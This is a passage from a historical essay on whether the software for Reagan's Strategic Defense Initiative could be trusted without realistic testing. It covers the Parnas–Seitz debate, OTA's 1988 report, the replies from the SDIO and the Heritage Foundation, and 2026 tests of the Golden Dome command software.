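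Cohen also cited the space shuttle as a system that relied on large, complex software. Parnas answered that NASA could delay a launch up to the last second, but the president could not telephone the Soviet Union and ask it to delay a war. Bowyer extended the comparison to other systems for his students. The table gives four of the six properties he considered.

| System | Must respond in real time | An opponent tries to fool it | An opponent controls the starting conditions | Needs coordinated computers in many places |
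|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | No | Yes | No | No |
| Telephone switching | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Space shuttle | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nuclear power plant | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fighter jet | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| SDI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fighter jet is the most similar system, but pilots fly jets many times before a war and engineers correct the faults they find. The comparison shows why success with the shuttle or the telephone network, which John McCarthy had cited, was weak evidence that SDI software would work, though it does not prove that the software would fail.

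Bowyer thought Parnas made the stronger technical argument. He simplified the exchange to Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it". This is a little unfair to Seitz, whose panel favoured independent battle groups partly because engineers could test one and draw conclusions about the others. Parnas also started from Reagan's call to make nuclear weapons obsolete, while Seitz emphasised the part of the speech about a research programme that would begin to eliminate the threat.

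A second debate with a similar title followed at Stanford on 19 December. Parnas spoke again, and the physicist Richard Garwin was also on the panel. CPSR member Dave Caulkins described the debate in *SDI Debate at Stanford* (Caulkins, 1985) and warned readers that his account might be biased.

### What connected the two programmes

Strategic Computing and the SDI were separate programmes, though people could easily confuse them. Both began in 1983, had similar names and were supposed to provide computers for battle management. The SDIO ran the SDI, while DARPA ran Strategic Computing, whose battle management demonstration was for a fleet at sea.

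OTA's 1988 report named DARPA as a source of computing technology for the SDI. It also noted that its table of the SDIO's budget left out DARPA's spending on projects the two agencies shared. The SDIO's accounts therefore understated the money going into such work, though we cannot tell from this how much of DARPA's share came from Strategic Computing.

The programmes may well have overlapped in hardware. Strategic Computing paid for research on new computer architectures and on gallium arsenide chips, which withstand some forms of radiation better than silicon chips and would therefore be useful on a satellite during a nuclear war. The SDI could have benefited from these chips even if the research on artificial intelligence had produced nothing.

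Defense Department advisers also listed missile defence among seven promising military applications of machine intelligence. DARPA adopted three of the seven for Strategic Computing and was considering the others.

According to Gizmodo, the critic Chris Hables Gray went further in 1988, arguing that the SDI's battle manager was "conceptually (though not administratively)" part of Strategic Computing. The programme's leaders denied any link. If their denial covered all of DARPA's computing research, it is hard to reconcile with the joint projects. But Gray's claim is an inference from the two programmes' similar aims, since both sought machines that could make sense of a battle faster than people could.

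A common aim doesn't establish that the SDI depended on DARPA's artificial intelligence. The Air Force was doing its own research on the subject. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Harvest and Seedtime in C3I* (1985), Lieutenant General Melvin Chubb, who commanded the Air Force's Electronic Systems Division, listed artificial intelligence among the technologies that the SDI was pushing forward. The Eastport Study Group had not relied on a breakthrough in the field. Strategic Computing's failure to achieve machine intelligence therefore did not by itself rule out the SDI's battle management, and success would not have removed the difficulty of testing it.

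The critics of Strategic Computing and the SDI are easier to connect than the two programmes' budgets. CPSR opposed both programmes, Jacky wrote about both, and Parnas's essays included one on artificial intelligence. Before speaking on the SDI at MIT, Weizenbaum had an article on military computing in Science for the People's *Computing the Future* (1985), an issue that also carried an article critical of Strategic Computing. The critics shared the argument that designers cannot foresee everything an enemy might do, which applied to a robot vehicle as well as to a missile defence.

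### Whether CPSR's politics weakened its case

CPSR had a political aim, although as a non-profit organisation it described its work as educational and could not lobby for particular laws. Its founders had met to discuss what computer professionals could do for nuclear disarmament, and its general statement deplored the use of their skills to develop weapons.

McCarthy thought that attitudes like these had influenced the technical verdict. In an August 1985 draft, he wrote that opponents of the SDI had no basis in computer science for predicting failure, and that "a will to fail" would find obstacles. McCarthy was politically active too. In his *Statement on SDI for RISKS* (1985), he recalled using a press conference at an artificial intelligence meeting to say that no principle of computer science ruled out such programs. He also wrote to three congressmen at the suggestion of an SDI supporter.

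CPSR answered that its case rested on its members' knowledge of computers. Much of that case holds up regardless of the group's politics. The Fletcher panel, working for the Defense Department, had said that only a war could fully test the system. Parnas reached his conclusions after years of work for the Navy and did not share all of CPSR's objections to military computing. CPSR also gave its opponents half the speaking places at MIT.

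Politics still affected how the critics presented the argument. At MIT, Parnas said that the SDI would weaken the United States, which does not follow from anything about software. CPSR's claim that trustworthy code was impossible also went further than the evidence, which showed only that nobody could test the code realistically.

Computer scientists had no agreed way to settle the dispute. In *Speaking as scientists*, Slayton compares them with the physicists who argued over the SDI's weapons. The physicists found some common ground in natural laws, which let them calculate, for instance, how much power a laser would need. The computing experts remained divided, with McCarthy appealing to theory and CPSR relying on practical experience.

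## The 1988 report: why peacetime tests could not settle the question

While computer scientists argued over the SDI in public, Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment for a second study. The law funding the government for fiscal year 1986 called for a classified report with a public version. House and Senate negotiators added that the study must analyse "the feasibility of meeting SDI computer software requirements". OTA delivered the classified report at the end of August 1987.

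OTA and the Defense Department then took until the end of March 1988 to agree on a public text. The department cleared nine chapters and withheld three, which dealt with how the Soviets might deceive, jam or destroy the defence. OTA printed the main conclusions of the withheld chapters and complained that the decision "stifles rational public debate". Those chapters mattered for the software because its designers would have to anticipate the same countermeasures.

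The study's 18-member advisory panel included David Parnas and Charles Seitz, who had opposed each other at MIT, and Victor Vyssotsky, who had been responsible for Safeguard's software. It also included Gerold Yonas, formerly the SDIO's chief scientist, and O'Dean Judd, who held that post by the time the report came out. Members did not have to endorse the text, and OTA took sole responsibility for it.

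### Errors and trust

Both sides agreed that a program of this size would contain errors, so OTA asked whether anyone could trust it despite them. It defined a catastrophic failure as a fall in performance to 10 percent or less of what was expected. For example, a defence meant to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000. OTA admitted that the 10 percent figure was arbitrary. It considered software trustworthy if people could be confident that the probability of a flaw that could cause such a failure was acceptably low, such as less than 1 in 1,000 after testing. This measure was new, and nobody had yet published data on it.

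In their letter to Congress, the AT&T Bell Laboratories engineers wrote that telephone software had about one error per thousand lines when it entered service, despite extensive testing and simulation. At that rate, a program of 10 million lines would enter service with about 10,000 errors. Counting them would not show whether the defence would work, because a single error could disable it even if nearly all the others were harmless.

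### What tests can show

John Shore, a software specialist on OTA's panel, had calculated that a pocket calculator's program for adding two eight-digit numbers would take about 1.3 billion years to test on every possible pair, at one sum per second. (The figure fits if either number can be negative, which gives about 40 million billion pairs.) A computer doing a billion sums per second could finish in about 15 months, but missile defence software would have far more possible inputs and internal states than an adding program.

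Developers therefore test only some situations. Flight tests of the software for the Navy's A-7 attack aircraft cost about $300,000, and OTA noted that such costs limit developers to relatively few scenarios. For Safeguard, engineers installed a test version on Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll, and tested it against one or two incoming missiles at a time.

Engineers can often make up for limited hardware testing by calculating an average time between failures from the failure rates of the parts, usually assuming that parts fail at random and independently of one another. OTA explained that this method is misleading for software because a program fails when a particular input meets a particular internal state, and it will fail again whenever that combination recurs. Replacing a faulty program with an identical copy, as one would replace a worn part, leaves the fault in place. Correcting the fault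 creates a different program, so the old failure record no longer applies.

Extra software meant to handle failures can also cause them. The space shuttle had four computers running the same flight program and a fifth running a different program as a backup. Twenty minutes before one of the shuttle's first launches, the backup could not synchronise with the other four, and NASA had to postpone the flight.

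OTA acknowledged recent research showing that testers could estimate a program's failure rate if they chose the inputs in a statistically sound way. The following illustration, which is not OTA's, shows what this would require of a missile defence. If the probability of catastrophic failure in any one battle is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent test battles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, the testers need enough battles to bring this chance down to 5 percent when *p* is exactly 1 in 1,000:

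0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The software would have to complete about 3,000 battles without a catastrophic failure. After 100 flawless battles, the testers could say with the same confidence only that the failure rate was below about 3 percent. After ten, they could say only that it was below about 26 percent.

Computers could easily run 3,000 simulated battles. At half an hour each, they would take about two months, even one after another. But the calculation works only if the simulated battles are representative of real ones. The Soviets would choose their attack, probably looking for one that the software would handle badly, and American testers had no way of knowing how likely each choice was. They would also have to restart the count after every change to the program.

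### Simulating an unknown enemy

Engineers normally check a simulation by comparing its predictions with real events. OTA could not see how anyone would collect that real-world data for a missile defence. Nobody had observed a mass launch of enemy missiles through a sky full of nuclear explosions, and nobody knew which countermeasures the Soviets would choose. Repeated failures in simulation would show that the software was undependable, and success would justify some confidence in it, but nobody could measure how much.

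The Soviets would also partly control how often the Americans had to rewrite the software, since each new Soviet missile or decoy might require changes. Because repairs can introduce new errors, programmers eventually add errors faster than they remove them and have to start again, as the Navy had done at least five times with a shipboard command system from the early 1960s. OTA thought missile defence software might never pass even its peacetime tests, because each repair could cause the next test to fail.

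Changing requirements can damage software even without an enemy, as the Navy found with a new class of destroyers. A year into developing the ships' combat software, the Navy added a requirement for active electronic warfare, then dropped the requirement a year later. On the first ship's maiden voyage, the captain reported that the ship could not perform its function because of software deficiencies. OTA said the changes were probably only one of the causes of the deficiencies.

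Software developers at an OTA workshop in January 1987 agreed unanimously that nobody should start writing the programs without a clear statement of what the system had to do. The SDIO planned to build the defence in three phases, and to commit to the first with only a "partial understanding" of the next. OTA accepted that the software could grow in phases, but only if its designers knew the final architecture and performance requirements before they began. Under the SDIO's timetable, they probably would not have known these in time.

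### Comparing the SDI with Safeguard and the telephone network

OTA identified seven characteristics of large systems that people had come to trust, and checked whether the SDI, Safeguard and the American telephone network had them.

| What helps people trust a system | Telephone network | Safeguard | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and heavy use, including misuse | Yes | No | No |
| Operating conditions that engineers can predict | Yes | No | No |
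| Failures that cost users little | Yes | No | No |
| Requirements that rarely change | Yes | Yes | No |
| Earlier systems that engineers understood well | Yes | Yes | No |
| A design that is simple | Yes | Uncertain | Unknown |
| A carefully controlled development process | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

The table lists two unknowns for the SDI because nobody had designed its software yet. Safeguard's developers could learn from a series of systems going back to the Second World War, when the M-9 gun director eventually achieved a 90 percent success rate against German V-1 flying bombs. But Safeguard never faced an attack, so the table cannot show whether stable requirements and good predecessors would have been enough.

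Solomon Buchsbaum, an executive vice-president of AT&T Bell Laboratories who had chaired the Defense Science Board, thought the telephone network was the most relevant comparison. He told a Senate subcommittee that "most if not all of the essential attributes" of the battle management system already existed in comparable systems on the ground. The engineers who warned Congress about errors in telephone software worked for the same company.

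Buchsbaum was right that the telephone network showed people could build and run very large systems of connected computers. OTA answered that the network had developed in small steps over about 100 years. When a new switching system failed, engineers could bring back the old one and reroute calls in the meantime. They could also measure the traffic and specify the signals themselves, and the people who tried to cheat the network generally wanted it to keep working.

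### What "significant probability" meant

OTA concluded that there was "a significant probability" that the defence would fail catastrophically the first time the country used it in a real war. It defined "significant" in brackets as "large enough to take seriously", but gave no number. A 10 percent chance of failure would fit that definition, although success would still be far more likely.

Newspapers obtained the findings before publication and made them sound stronger. In April 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*, citing the Washington Post, reported that the system "likely" would fail catastrophically. On 5 May, the Post printed a joint letter from OTA's director, John Gibbons, and the SDIO's director, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who wrote that a significant probability was not the same as a likelihood.

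Holmes (1988) quoted the letter in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, a Heritage Foundation paper, but went too far the other way, writing that failure was theoretically possible but that its chances were "remote". OTA's definition does not support this either, since few people would make a remote chance of failure a principal finding.

OTA published the report on 7 June. The next day the White House spokesman, Marlin Fitzwater, said that Reagan had not yet been briefed on it but still believed in the SDI and had no plans to change his policy, according to Stars and Stripes' *Reagan still supports Star wars defense despite critical study* (1988).

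### The replies from the SDIO and the Heritage Foundation

OTA printed the SDIO's reply alongside its own finding. Officials said the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. They pointed out that the armed forces had deployed the Minuteman nuclear missile and the Aegis ship defence without complete system tests.

The Minuteman example resembles the Eastport Study Group's comparison with nuclear missiles, and OTA acknowledged that nobody had tried those missiles in a war either. But a Minuteman does not have to tell warheads from decoys. Aegis is closer to the SDI, though it was not designed to work partly in space or amid nuclear explosions. OTA also wrote that Aegis's success was "not yet fully determined".

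By June 1987 the SDIO had spent or planned to spend $275.9 million on battle management, including $78.2 million on simulations and the technology for running them. OTA found only $2.5 million for developing new software engineering methods, less than 1 percent of the total, along with $3.1 million for fault tolerance and $4.6 million for proving programs correct. It expressed "some concern" that the hardest problems were getting so little money. But it also concluded that foreseeable improvements in software engineering would not remove the risk of catastrophic failure, so a larger budget would not have settled the question.

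The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), written by the defence consultant Robert Jarrell, defended simulation in more detail. Jarrell argued that a program cannot distinguish simulated data from data from a real attack, so engineers could test its responses to every kind of attack, likely or unlikely. They could also insert errors to see whether the program recovered. Physical experiments would confirm that the simulations were accurate.

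Jarrell cited an SDIO experiment of September 1986, Delta 180, which tracked a rocket in space and destroyed it by collision. The experiment's software had about a million lines, took six months to write and worked perfectly the first time. Jarrell also described Brilliant Pebbles, a newer plan for thousands of small interceptors in orbit, each with its own computer. Private estimates put the Brilliant Pebbles software at 700,000 lines, compared with the SDIO's estimate of 20 to 40 million for a complete defence.

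Delta 180 is good evidence that a large program can work on its first use, although the SDIO's own engineers had arranged the encounter. Jarrell is also right about simulators, but they help only with attacks that somebody has thought to simulate. Physical experiments could check how a rocket flies or how a sensor responds to heat, but they could not reveal a decoy that the Soviets were keeping secret. Brilliant Pebbles would probably have been easier to test than a central system, but its interceptors could still have all made the same mistake in recognising targets.

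Jarrell's strongest objection was that critics applied a double standard, since they accepted nuclear missiles without a full-scale trial. Whether this double standard was unfair depended on whether the country planned to keep or give up its missiles.

### Whether an untested defence could deter

Like John McCarthy, OTA thought that an imperfect defence might still deter an attack, because Soviet leaders could not be sure that it would fail. A president and Congress might therefore decide to trust software that had passed every available peacetime test. If deterrence succeeded, Americans would "never know, and never need to know" whether the software would have worked in a war.

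The argument suited the SDIO's proposed first phase, which OTA thought might destroy anywhere from a few to a modest fraction of Soviet warheads. That system would change the balance between the two countries so little that the risk of a software failure might seem acceptable. But OTA did not think the United States would want to base a major change in its nuclear strategy on a system it had little confidence in. OTA also noted that the system might not deter the Soviets if they had a secret countermeasure, such as a bug planted by a disloyal programmer, that made them confident of defeating it.

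### The end of the SDI and the tests of Golden Dome

The SDI was never deployed or used in battle, either of which might have tested OTA's judgment. Abrahamson resigned in September 1988, and the Los Angeles Times' *Fading ‘Star Wars’* reported his view that the programme would lose its special place at the White House whoever won the November election. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO)'s *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative, 1989* (1989) cut the estimated cost of the first phase from $115 billion to $69 billion. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, found in *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992) that the programme had spent billions of dollars and repeatedly changed its objectives and design. In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the SDIO the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization and gave priority to defence against shorter-range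 missiles.

Testing remained a problem under the new name. According to *Political Pressure, Hasty Testing Marred Star Wars Program*, an independent panel found that officials had raised the risk of failure by accepting shortened timetables and a minimal number of flight tests.

The United States later built a defence against a few long-range missiles from "a rogue actor" (Senate Armed Services Committee hearing transcript, 2026). Its current programme, Golden Dome, is more ambitious. President Donald Trump wants it to protect the whole country with weapons and sensors on the ground and in space. Defense One's *Golden Dome defenders push back on $1.2T cost estimate* (2026) reported that the Pentagon projects a cost of $180 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion. General Michael Guetlein, who leads the programme, said the higher figure did not reflect current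 plans.

Golden Dome's designers, unlike the SDI's, can learn from command software that armed forces have used in combat. Lieutenant General Collins, director of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, told Congress in 2026 that such software links the Aegis, Patriot and THAAD interceptor systems. Collins also said that American, Israeli and partner forces had defeated Iranian attacks on Israel in October 2024, June 2025 and March 2026, the first of which involved more than 200 ballistic missiles. Operators can study these battles and then correct the software, as OTA wanted. But the attackers used no nuclear weapons, so the battles provide little evidence of how the software would perform amid nuclear explosions or against thousands of warheads and decoys.

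Golden Dome's first two large tests focused on command software, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). One took place in June 2026 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's vice director, said in August that the tests were meant to validate the software and new links between sensors and weapons, over the longest ranges yet. His office planned "bigger and more complex" tests over the next year to find out where the system fails, if Congress approved the money. The Pentagon had not published Golden Dome's design, so outsiders could not judge how closely the tests resembled an attack by an enemy trying to defeat it.

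Military leaders also want artificial intelligence to play a key role in the command system, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. The Pentagon has reorganised the office that independently checks its weapons tests. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, Congress's auditors warned that this makes weapons more likely to reach the forces with "undocumented shortfalls", though they did not identify a confirmed case.
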